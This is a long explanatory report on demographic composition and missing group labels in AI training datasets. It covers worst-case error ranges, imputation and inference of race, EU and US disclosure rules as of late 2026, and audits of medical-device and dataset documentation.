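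Diabetes figures in the US data show how unknown values can distort a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues found type 2 diabetes in 12.4% of White patients and 13.7% of Pacific Islander patients when they used the race in the health records. With census labels, the figures were 11.5% and 17.0%, so the gap grew from 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points (calculated before rounding). Only part of this change comes from unknown values. The White figure fell because the census labels added White patients whose race was missing from the health records, and only 7.1% of them had diabetes. The larger rise for Pacific Islanders came from people whose race differed between the two sources. Pacific Islanders with no race in the health records had a rate of 13.0%, so adding them could not have raised the figure above 13.7%.

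### What unknowns do to an error rate

Now suppose the 10,000 records are a test set. The model makes 100 errors among the 1,000 people known to be in group B, an error rate of 10%, and 400 errors among the 2,000 people whose group is unknown.

B's error rate is lowest, at 3.8% (100 out of 2,600), if all 1,600 correct cases belong to B and all 400 errors belong to A. It is highest, at 35.7% (500 out of 1,400), if the 400 errors belong to B and the 1,600 correct cases belong to A. The published figure of 10% is therefore compatible with a model that works very well for B and with one that fails on B more than a third of the time.

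The comparison between the groups is just as uncertain, because the test doesn't establish which group the model serves worse. If the model makes 350 errors among the 7,000 people known to be in A, the known error rates are 5% for A and 10% for B. In the best case for B, A's rate rises to 750 out of 7,400, or 10.1%, and the model works better for B. In the worst case for B, A's rate falls to 350 out of 8,600, or 4.1%, and B's rate is almost 32 percentage points higher.

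Knowing how many of the unknowns belong to B is not enough to determine B's error rate. If the hospital calculation is right and the number is 500, the rate could still be anywhere from 6.7% (100 out of 1,500) to 33.3% (500 out of 1,500), because nobody knows how many of those 500 are among the errors.

These extremes are unlikely, but B's true error rate may be higher than 10%. The error rate among the unknowns is 20%, twice the rate recorded for B and four times the rate for A. Whatever made their group hard to record, such as a poor photograph or a rushed appointment, may also have made their cases harder to classify.

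### Deleting, labelling and filling in

Deleting incomplete records is the simplest way to handle missing values, and a common one. *Ethnic inequalities in multiple long-term health conditions in the United Kingdom* reviewed seven studies of how common multiple conditions are in different ethnic groups. Three excluded people with missing ethnicity, one inferred ethnicity from postcodes and census data, and one kept people of unknown ethnicity in the analysis. Only one of the seven compared people with and without ethnicity data, a check that could show whether deletion had changed the sample.

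Deleting records with unknown values can remove much of a dataset, as happened with PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs of skin lesions. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used it in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* to test models trained on other images (a later section covers the experiment). They needed each patient's sex, so they removed the 804 records, out of 2,298, that didn't list it. The remaining records were almost perfectly balanced, with 741 from men and 753 from women, but women's share of the full collection could be anywhere from 33% to 68%, depending on how many of the removed records came from women.

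Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020) report in *PAD-UFES-20* that most fields depend on what patients answered during the appointment. They left a field blank if it had no answer and entered "UNK" if the patient didn't know. They also blanked clearly wrong entries that they couldn't correct from the paper files. It seems unlikely that patients refused to state their sex in a third of the records, so incomplete forms are a more plausible cause. If staff filled in forms more carefully for lesions that needed surgery, deleting incomplete records would also change the mix of diagnoses.

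A second treatment is to keep the records and count "unknown" as a category of its own. This is honest reporting because it leaves nobody out, but it can mislead readers who take the category for a real group. In the test set above, the 20% error rate among the unknowns could be the same for everyone in the category. If 500 of them belong to B, it could also combine a rate of 5% for A with a rate of 65% for B.

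Using "unknown" as a model input can also cause errors. In the English records, people of unknown ethnicity had fewer illnesses, so a model could learn to treat a blank as a sign of good health. It might then underestimate the risk for a seriously ill patient whose ethnicity was left blank because the ambulance crew was busy. The pattern would also disappear once the clinic began recording ethnicity.

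A third treatment is imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate based on other information. The crudest version assigns every unknown to the largest group. In the example, all 2,000 would go to A, and B's share would be 10%, the lowest possible value. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing value, analyses each completed dataset separately and combines the results, so the final estimate reflects some of the uncertainty. The standard form assumes that values are missing at random. If people in B refuse more often than similar people in A, every completed dataset will have too few people in B.

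Imputation can also make a performance gap look smaller. Suppose an analyst randomly assigns 500 of the 2,000 unknowns to B and the rest to A. Because the assignment ignores the model's errors, the model will be wrong about roughly 20% of the people in each group. The filled-in records will show no gap, even if the real one is large. Alderman and colleagues warn that even well-intentioned imputation can introduce bias.

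### Inferring a group from names, addresses or images

Analysts can also estimate a person's group from a name, an address or a photograph. This may be the only option for a dataset with almost no recorded values. In the pooled skin-image collection that Gröger and colleagues studied, so few images had a recorded skin type that the worst-case range for the share of dark skin would run from near 0% to near 100%. Their estimate of that share therefore depends heavily on the model that inferred the missing skin types.

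Errors in inferred group labels can hide a performance gap even if they are equally common in every group. Suppose 10,000 people have cancer, and 1,000 of them have dark skin. A diagnostic model misses 40% of cancers in dark skin and 10% in light skin. A second model infers skin tone from photographs and is right for 90% of people in each group. It labels 900 of the dark-skinned people as dark, but also 900 of the 9,000 light-skinned people. Half of the "dark" group therefore has light skin, and its measured miss rate is 25%. The measured rate for the "light" group is 10.4%. The measured gap is less than 15 points, while the real gap is 30.

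Inferring unknown race values from names and addresses can overstate disparities. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, cite tests on mortgage data with known race in which this tended to happen. They also note that Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, described in the previous section, supported the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally, a US bank, over car loans.

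This can happen when the method labels people as Black mainly if they live in largely Black neighbourhoods. If lenders approve fewer loans in those neighbourhoods because incomes are lower, the analysis will miss Black applicants who live elsewhere and have higher approval rates.

The categories behind such methods can also be too coarse. Ouyang and colleagues note that the census surname tables still combine Asian people and Pacific Islanders, so most analyses that use the tables can't separate the two groups. In their own data, Pacific Islanders had the highest share of missing values and a high rate of diabetes. Filling in their race from surnames would place them in a much larger group and hide both facts.

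### Measuring performance gaps without group labels

Kallus and colleagues studied what an auditor can legitimately conclude when group membership is missing for everyone. This is common in US lending, where the law does not permit lenders to collect race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. An auditor may have one dataset with lending decisions and applicants' counties, and another, such as the census, with counties and race. Kallus and colleagues proved that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, an auditor can use these two sources to determine only a range for the size of a disparity, an approach known as partial identification.

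The width of the range depends on how well the substitute information predicts race or the decision. Suppose lenders in one county approve 70 of every 100 applications, and 20 of the 100 applicants are Black. The 30 rejected applicants could include all 20 Black applicants or none of them, so the approval rate for Black applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%. In another county with the same overall approval rate, 90 of every 100 applicants are Black. Lenders there rejected only 30 applicants and approved only 70, so they must have approved between 60 and 70 of the 90 Black applicants, or 67% to 78%. Combining these limits across all counties gives the range for the whole country.

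The researchers tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications with self-reported race, so they could compare the ranges with the true disparities. They hid the race labels and used county, income or both instead. Every range contained the true disparity, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely changed the range. The range based on income alone narrowed if they assumed that people with similar incomes have similar patterns of race and approval. Under that assumption, lenders approved White applicants either more often than Black applicants or about equally often.

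Better substitutes for race labels gave clearer answers. In a second test, a model recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. In place of race labels, Kallus and colleagues used genetic markers related to both race and the dose a patient needs. With these markers, they could show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model correctly identified a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear even when they added information about other medicines. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) applies the same idea to separate, incomplete datasets that share little information, and reports useful limits in simulations and with real data.

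Missing labels do not always matter much. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census records. In each audit, a fixed rule chose between ordinary training and four alternatives that might narrow gaps between groups. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The comparison is rough because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Still, an auditor who saw only the first figure would have blamed the missing labels, even though the choice was unstable with every label present.

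However, Tomar kept every label for measuring the results and choosing a method. The finding therefore applies to labels missing during training, and doesn't make an error rate more reliable if a fifth of the test set's labels are unknown.

### Treating unknowns as a risk in practice

Under item 1.3c of the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets, documentation should describe the proportion, nature and causes of missing data, if known, particularly where these differ systematically between groups. It should also explain whether and how the dataset's makers dealt with the gaps, for example by imputation. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people in poverty, who may have more gaps in their records because they can't afford to travel to hospital appointments. They consider openness about a dataset's limitations a strength, and the absence of such information a limitation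 in itself.

Under a separate item, developers should check whether a dataset's limitations differ for people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Under another, they should report uncertain performance as a risk and plan how to monitor and reduce it.

The recommendations don't require a worst case, but it takes only a line or two to add one. The record for the invented skin dataset already gives the number and causes of the unknown skin tones, and its makers could add:

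> People with darker skin make up between 8% and 28% of the dataset, and between 16 and 216 of the 936 people with the cancer label.

A developer who reads this should plan for the 16 cancers, which are too few to test a model on, whatever the other 200 turn out to be. The developer could still report how well the model works on lighter skin, but shouldn't claim it works on darker skin. Until a better test is available, a clinic could use the model only for patients with lighter skin, or have a dermatologist assess everyone else without it.

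Knowing why values are missing shows whether more data is worth collecting. The hospitals could retake some of the 1,700 photographs that were too poorly lit to rate, or ask the dermatologists who saw the patients. Resolving all 1,700 would leave only the 300 refusals and narrow the range for darker skin from 20 percentage points to three. Existing records may be enough to fill the gaps. Over six months, the arthritis centres cut their missing race data by 94% without contacting any patients.

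Refusals to answer need a separate code from missing values. The arthritis registry used "Unknown" if the health record had no value and "Not Reported" if the patient had declined to answer, but staff at several centres confused the two. One centre found that many patients marked "Not Reported" did have a race listed in their health record. When the codes are mixed up, nobody can tell which gaps staff could fill and which they should leave because the patient declined to answer.

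### Good reasons to refuse, and warnings on everything

One objection is that people may have good reasons not to state their group, and that calling unknown values a risk puts pressure on them to answer. This danger is real, and Bogen warns that careless efforts to collect demographic data can increase surveillance of already marginalised communities and, at worst, lead to human rights abuses. She also argues that deferring too much to privacy can hinder work against discrimination, but that a lack of data doesn't justify collecting it indiscriminately.

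The risk comes from what developers claim about their model, and they can address it without pressing anyone for an answer. They can calculate a worst-case range from just the number of refusals and the errors among them, without knowing anyone's identity. Bogen also suggests comparing results by postcode, which avoids guessing any individual's race. This comparison can't show directly whether a system treats Black users worse, but it can show that the system works badly in largely Black areas. Respecting refusals has a drawback, because the groups with most reason to distrust data collection may end up with the least certain results. That is a reason to earn their trust, or to test the model with volunteers who know how researchers will use their answers.

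Another objection is that almost every dataset has some unknown values, so a warning on all of them would be uninformative. There is evidence that some gaps are harmless. When Banschbach and colleagues filled in the missing race data, their main finding hardly changed. Before the gaps were filled, Black children had 1.76 times the odds of more active arthritis compared with White children, and afterwards they had 1.61 times the odds. But half of the children with missing race or ethnicity also had no score for disease activity, so the comparison left many of them out. In the ambulance study, filling in race gave estimates similar to those from complete records for one aim.

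The record should state how much data is missing, because a warning without that figure is useless. Raumanns and colleagues removed images with no recorded age from their main training collection, but these were only 192 of 71,035 images, or 0.3%. Even if all 192 showed patients over 80, that group's share of the collection would hardly change. By contrast, 804 records in PAD-UFES-20, or 35%, had no sex label.

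Whether a gap matters also depends on the decision being made. Suppose a hospital will accept the model from the earlier test only if its error rate for group B is below 15%. With 2,000 unknowns and 400 errors among them, that rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 35.7%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model passes. With 20 unknowns and four errors among them, the rate would be between 9.8% and 10.4%, so the hospital could safely ignore the unknowns.

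## What do laws and standards ask for, and how complete are real records?

A hospital that wants a table of counts like the one for the invented skin dataset can rarely point to a law that entitles it to one. The main rules in the European Union and the United States tell developers to use representative data or to describe who is in it, and some don't deal with the people in the data at all. This was the position in early December 2026:

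| Rule | What it covers | Distribution, description or neither | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data, checks for bias, data gaps | Neither, though compliance is hard to show without counts | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Main characteristics of the datasets, for regulators | Description | Same dates |
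| EU summary template for general-purpose models | Sources and types of training content, for the public | Description of the content, with no demographic counts | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| US health-software certification rule | Demographic representativeness of training data | Description | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Whether data represent the intended patients | Description, plus results by subgroup | Draft of January 2025; not binding |
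| California's training-data transparency law | Sources, size and types of data | Neither | In force since January 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The current rules on their data, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, require training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people the system is intended to be used on. Providers have to look for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. They also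 have to identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

Article 10 sets no minimum number of records, doesn't mention a table of subgroups, and doesn't specify which of the two meanings of "representative" applies. The provider of a skin model could argue that its data match the mix of patients at the clinic, while a regulator could reply that 16 cancers in darker skin are too few. Both arguments depend on counts, so a careful provider will probably have to make the table anyway. The missing skin tones of 2,000 people would likely count as a gap that the provider has to identify.

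Providers can combine datasets to meet the standard, so a collection with few older people doesn't breach it if another collection makes up the shortfall. However, pooling helps less when the labels don't match, as Kunwor's skin datasets showed.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. For training data, the documentation must include a general description of the datasets, their origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected and labelled them. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for. A provider could describe a dataset's main characteristics without giving a joint distribution. The documentation goes to regulators and the bodies that certify products, not to the public.

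The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these requirements. For uses such as hiring and credit, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus did not change the duties on representative data, bias and data gaps. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to submit their technical documentation on a simplified form that the European Commission has yet to design. How much detail their documentation gives about datasets will depend on that form.

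The delay matters because the high-risk rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design may never have to meet Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Article 10 may also apply less fully to some regulated products. Where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

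National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the documentation through the market regulator if they need it for their work. For example, an equality body investigating a hiring tool could ask for the provider's analysis of who was in the training data, but a rejected applicant could not.

### Recording ethnicity under data protection law

Counting people by ethnicity requires recording their ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids without a specific legal ground. The restricted "special categories" include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, so a provider can count people by age and sex under the ordinary rules. Skin tone isn't listed either, but it can indicate racial origin, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat it as restricted.

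The AI Act always had an exception for detecting bias, in Article 10(5). The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a wider version in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
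- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions allow an internal check for bias but make it hard to keep a lasting record. The permission covers finding and correcting bias, so a company could not safely rely on it just to fill in a datasheet. Because no other party may see the data, an outside auditor would need a different legal ground to recount the people in each group. Deletion also makes later checks difficult. Suppose a company finds that its model works badly for one ethnic group, corrects this, and deletes the ethnicity column. If it retrains the model a year later, it would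 have to collect the information again to measure the gap.

A company can partly solve this by tabulating the demographic data before deleting the column. Totals for large groups don't identify anyone, so they should normally fall outside data protection law, and the company could keep and publish them. However, only the cross-tabulations made before deletion would survive. Deleting the column also conflicts with STANDING Together's advice to keep people's original answers alongside recoded ones. A hospital that holds ethnicity data for another lawful purpose, such as care, isn't relying on Article 4a, so it doesn't have to follow that article's deletion rule.

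The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use such systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, as long as bias could harm health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. It also states that this wider permission creates no duty to look for bias, so a company can still choose not to test how its chatbot treats different ethnic groups.

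Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the exception limited to strictly necessary processing, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, in a joint opinion of January 2026 reported by the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test and lets providers use the exception now, so they can prepare for the high-risk rules before those rules apply to them.

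### General-purpose models and California's law

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind chatbots, must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies use it to give the size of the data in broad ranges, describe the main types of content, name large public datasets and list the most heavily used web domains. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Omnibus did not change either date. The template, designed largely with copyright holders in mind, has no table for recording the age, sex or ethnicity of people in the data.

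California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians. It requires them to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), when the data were collected, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. Developers don't have to say whose personal information the data contain.

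### A US health rule that is about to end

The US rule closest to the subject covers software for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public insurer for older people. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software comes with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, a set often called a model card.

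*Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide to the requirement, quotes the regulation. Developers had to provide a "description of demographic representativeness" of the training data, an item that refers to nine variables: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances that affect health, and assessments of health status. They also had to describe the representativeness of any outside data they had tested the tool on, and report measures of the tool's fairness.

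The rule therefore required developers to describe the data but not to report its demographic distribution. At a minimum, the description had to cover the variables that the tool used as inputs, so the developer of a sepsis alert based on age, pulse and blood pressure could argue that describing the ages was enough. Yet a model can work worse for one ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input, and that is when a buyer most needs to know who was in the data.

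The rule allowed developers to state that information on outside testing was unavailable, but they could not do this for the training data. The answers were in plain language and went only to "a limited set of identified users" of the software. Patients and researchers had no right to see them.

In December 2025, the federal office that runs the certification programme proposed to abolish the model cards. The proposal, summarised in the ASTP/ONC fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office ultimately removed 14 criteria. The final rule still abolished the model cards. This change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026),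 and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the same date for most of the rule.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor such tools, rather than clinicians. That seems a good answer to the first reason, since a committee deciding whether to install a tool in a children's ward needs to know the age distribution of its training set, even if the doctors treating patients there don't. The third reason is also weak for tools that are not medical devices, because many decision-support tools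 fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule.

Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. Large hospitals with specialist lawyers will find that easier than small rural ones.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI that does count as a medical device. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their training and test data represent the intended patients by age, sex, race, ethnicity and similar characteristics, and that they report performance for subgroups. It also includes a sample model card for users. Guidance of this kind isn't binding, though a company that ignores it may face more questions during review. The draft comes closer to asking for a distribution than any of the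 binding rules above, but manufacturers can still decide how much detail to publish.

### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards for industry. Its profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, dates from July 2024 and contains just over 200 suggested actions. One of them is to review, document and measure sources of bias in training data, including how well the data cover demographic groups and subgroups. The profile doesn't provide a form for doing so.

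Two years later, NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. The basic dataset template has seven fields, and only the one that identifies the dataset is compulsory. A more detailed version, the default profile, divides these fields into dozens of subfields, but none is for the age, sex, ethnicity or skin tone of the people in the data.

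The closest subfield is "data analysis", which gives label consistency and "data balance" as examples. The data validation subfield below it includes "assessments of the adequacy of the data distribution" and is compulsory if the dataset has a defined use. Balance could refer to the share of images with cancer as easily as to the share of women. The makers of the invented skin dataset could arguably comply by writing that cancers make up 9.4% of the images and that they judged this adequate for the purpose.

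Another subfield covers limitations such as "coverage gaps". The draft recommends completing this subfield if the provider knows of a gap that users might not notice. This favours providers who haven't looked for gaps, because a company that never recorded skin tone doesn't know that its data contain only 16 cancers in darker skin. The draft mentions missing values only as something that providers fill in or tidy up while preparing the data, and has no place to report how many there were. The subfield on annotators covers their role and how far they agreed with each other, but not their backgrounds, which the data statements described earlier also cover.

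The default profile requires a description of any information in a dataset that could identify people. A reader could therefore learn that a dataset has an ethnicity column without learning what the column contains.

The omission could be fixed through a "profile", which anyone can write to add fields to the draft's template or make optional ones compulsory for a particular kind of data. A group of hospitals could publish a profile for medical images that requires a joint table of age, sex and skin tone, with a row for unknown values. Manufacturers could then state that their documentation conforms to it. Public comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST intends to revise the draft and submit it to the committees that write international AI standards, where NIST will be one of many participants. NIST could correct the omission in its revision, or the committees could correct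 it later.

### How often real records include demographics

The best-studied records are the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a medical device. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report the ages of those people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) covers 691 devices from the same period. In that study, 95.5% of the summaries had no demographic information, and 53.3% did not give the size of the training sample.

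The two results don't quite agree. If 18.4% of the devices had a reported age, at most 81.6% could have had no demographic information. The teams reviewed almost the same devices, so they must have counted different things, perhaps because one accepted an average age and the other required more detail. For race and ethnicity, both sets of figures suggest a reporting rate below 5%.

These audits cover public summaries, and manufacturers may have given the FDA more information confidentially. Many of the figures also describe the people a device was tested on, not the people whose data trained it. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device may have access only to the public summary.

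Guidance seems to have helped a little. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 points, including data sources, demographics and performance, and found an average of 3.3. Summaries from after 2021, when the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published principles of good practice, scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones, though other changes over the same years may explain some of the rise.

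Records for public image collections are not much more complete. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen and colleagues (2022) found 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Skin type was recorded for 2,436 of the images, or 2.3%. Ten of those showed type V skin and one showed type VI. The more recent collection pooled by Gröger and colleagues is about ten times as large, but the share of images with a recorded skin type was still below 3%.

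*A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan et al., 2021) identified 94 open datasets containing more than 500,000 images in total. Khan and colleagues judged the reporting of age, sex and ethnicity to be poor, even as totals for a whole dataset. Age and sex are on almost every patient's hospital record and raise fewer legal problems than ethnicity, so their absence is more likely to come from how researchers prepared the files than from difficulty obtaining the information.

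Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, suggests an outline for dataset cards, the descriptions that makers write for their datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. These figures suggest that makers write more when they expect readers, or that people prefer well-documented datasets, but the study can't separate the two explanations. The section on considerations for use, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text. Even a card with every section filled in may lack a demographic count, because the outline doesn't ask for a table of subgroups.

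### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The audits are the main argument for requiring disclosure, since they show that most makers leave demographics out when they can choose. Makers also have a commercial reason to leave them out. Suppose two companies sell skin models trained on equally skewed data. One publishes a table showing 16 cancers in darker skin, and the other writes that its data come from "a diverse population". A buyer will probably worry more about the first. A rule that applied to both companies would remove the disadvantage of being honest. Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, so a duty to publish could improve a dataset before anyone outside the company reads about it.

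Cost is the most common objection. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the US government expects the new certification rule to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers all the rule's changes, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so it should not be quoted as the price of model cards. If a dataset already includes demographic attributes, making a table of them takes an afternoon. If two annotators had to rate the skin tone of 10,000 photographs at ten seconds each, the work would take about 56 hours. Paying for those hours would cost little compared with 10,000 biopsies, but the same job for a billion web images would take more than 600 years of continuous work, too long to do by hand. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many companies expect a standard format to reduce the time and expertise that documentation takes.

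Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing a dataset's sources than to disclosing its demographics. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued to block California's law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal valuable secrets about its data. A list of sources could help a competitor copy a dataset. A table of ages and skin tones is much less useful for that because it doesn't reveal where the photographs came from, but it could still reveal a company's plans. If a company known for adult heart monitors published a table showing that half the people in its training set were under five, competitors could guess what it planned to sell next. Publishing the table only when the product goes on sale would avoid most such problems.

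The third objection is that companies will treat compulsory records as a formality and copy the same safe sentences from one form to the next. The American model cards were open to this because companies were asked for descriptions and could write "broadly representative of US adults". Numbers leave less room for vague wording, and an auditor can check them against the data. They can still mislead if a company merges small groups into "other" or reports each attribute only separately.

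A requirement to publish counts could also reward companies for not collecting data. A company that never asked about skin tone could comply with a single row that reads "unknown: 10,000". It would have less to explain than a competitor that recorded skin tone for 8,000 people and found that some tones were underrepresented. To prevent this, a regulator would have to treat a high share of unknown values as a reason to restrict the company's claims about its product. In the EU, the company could reply, at least for ethnicity, that the law allows it to collect such data only when strictly necessary.

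## Why would a skewed training set make a model worse for some groups?

A buyer who learns that a dataset contains only 16 cancers in darker skin will probably expect the model to work worse on darker skin. Theory supports that expectation only under some conditions, and those conditions determine whether adding more records from the group would help.

### Average error favours the larger group

Training adjusts a model in small steps that lower its average error across the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a subgroup with 5% of the records carries about 5% of the weight in that average. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, derives the same proportion for a subgroup's contribution to each step. The imbalance can do harm early in training. *INO-SGD* (2026) describes an initial phase in which results for the minority drop or fluctuate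 while results for the majority improve as normal.

Suppose a blood test gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. In group A, everyone above 6 has the disease, and in group B, everyone above 4 has it. A very simple model has a single threshold for everyone, and training has to choose it:

| Threshold | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average if B is 5% of the data | Average if B is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
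| 4 | 20% | 0% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 1% | 10% |

If B is 5% of the data, a threshold of 6 has the lowest average error, only 1%. It makes no mistakes in A, but it misses the third of B's cases with readings between 4 and 6.

In this example the best threshold stays at 6 until B makes up half of the data. Real test readings for sick and healthy people overlap, so the threshold moves gradually as B's share grows. Suppose the chance of disease rises along the same S-shaped curve in both groups (a logistic curve with a slope of 1) and reaches 50% at a reading of 6 in A and 4 in B. The best single threshold is then about 5.9 if B is 5% of the data, 5.5 if B is 30%, and 5.0 if B is half. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, unequal group sizes alone create a gap in positive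 predictions, which grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half.

The harm depends on whether the groups need different rules. If 6 were the right threshold for both, the model could make no errors on B even if B were only 1% of the data. Moritz Hardt's 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake user names. A short, common name suggests a real person in one culture, but many real names in another are long and unique. A slide by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, in the blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016), shows minority loan applicants who are more creditworthy than the majority but score lower on the SAT, a US college admission test. A single cut-off fitted to everybody would follow the majority and reject minority applicants who would have repaid.

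A model can also fail a group whose members it ranks correctly. In both A and B, every sick person has a higher reading than every healthy person, so the AUC is a perfect 1 in each group and all the errors come from the shared threshold. Chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models on patients with recorded race from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between race groups. At the shared threshold, however, the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

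These results locate the gap at the threshold but don't establish that skewed data caused it. Race groups within a hospital can also differ in age, how common a disease is, and how staff take the X-rays. The pattern persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues built models on image-processing networks they had pretrained on race-balanced data. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains the model.

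### Few examples give noisy estimates

Using a separate threshold for each group is the obvious solution to the blood-test problem, but B's threshold then depends only on B's records. If those records cover 20 people with evenly spaced readings, the readings are about half a point apart. Any threshold between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one fits the records equally well, and a threshold half a point off would misclassify 5% of B.

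Where sick and healthy people have the same readings, estimates improve more slowly as records are added. Suppose half of the people in B with a reading of 4 are sick. An estimate of that rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points if it is based on 25 such people, and by about one point if it is based on 2,500, because this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) proves a related result for its own statistical method, whose estimates become more variable as the minority's share approaches zero, even if nothing else about the groups changes.

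When a model is trained to minimize average error, a group's weight depends on its share of the data, but the noise in estimates for that group depends mainly on how many examples it has. A group that makes up 1% of ten million records has 100,000 examples, which is plenty for most estimates, but it still carries only 1% of the weight in training. A record of the dataset therefore needs to include both each group's share and its count.

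Sharing one model between groups can reduce the noise. Chen, Johansson and Sontag report in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) that fitting a separate model for each group raised both groups' error rates in preliminary tests, because each model had fewer records to learn from. Hardt adds that separate models require a decision-maker to act on race or sex, which people may object to in itself.

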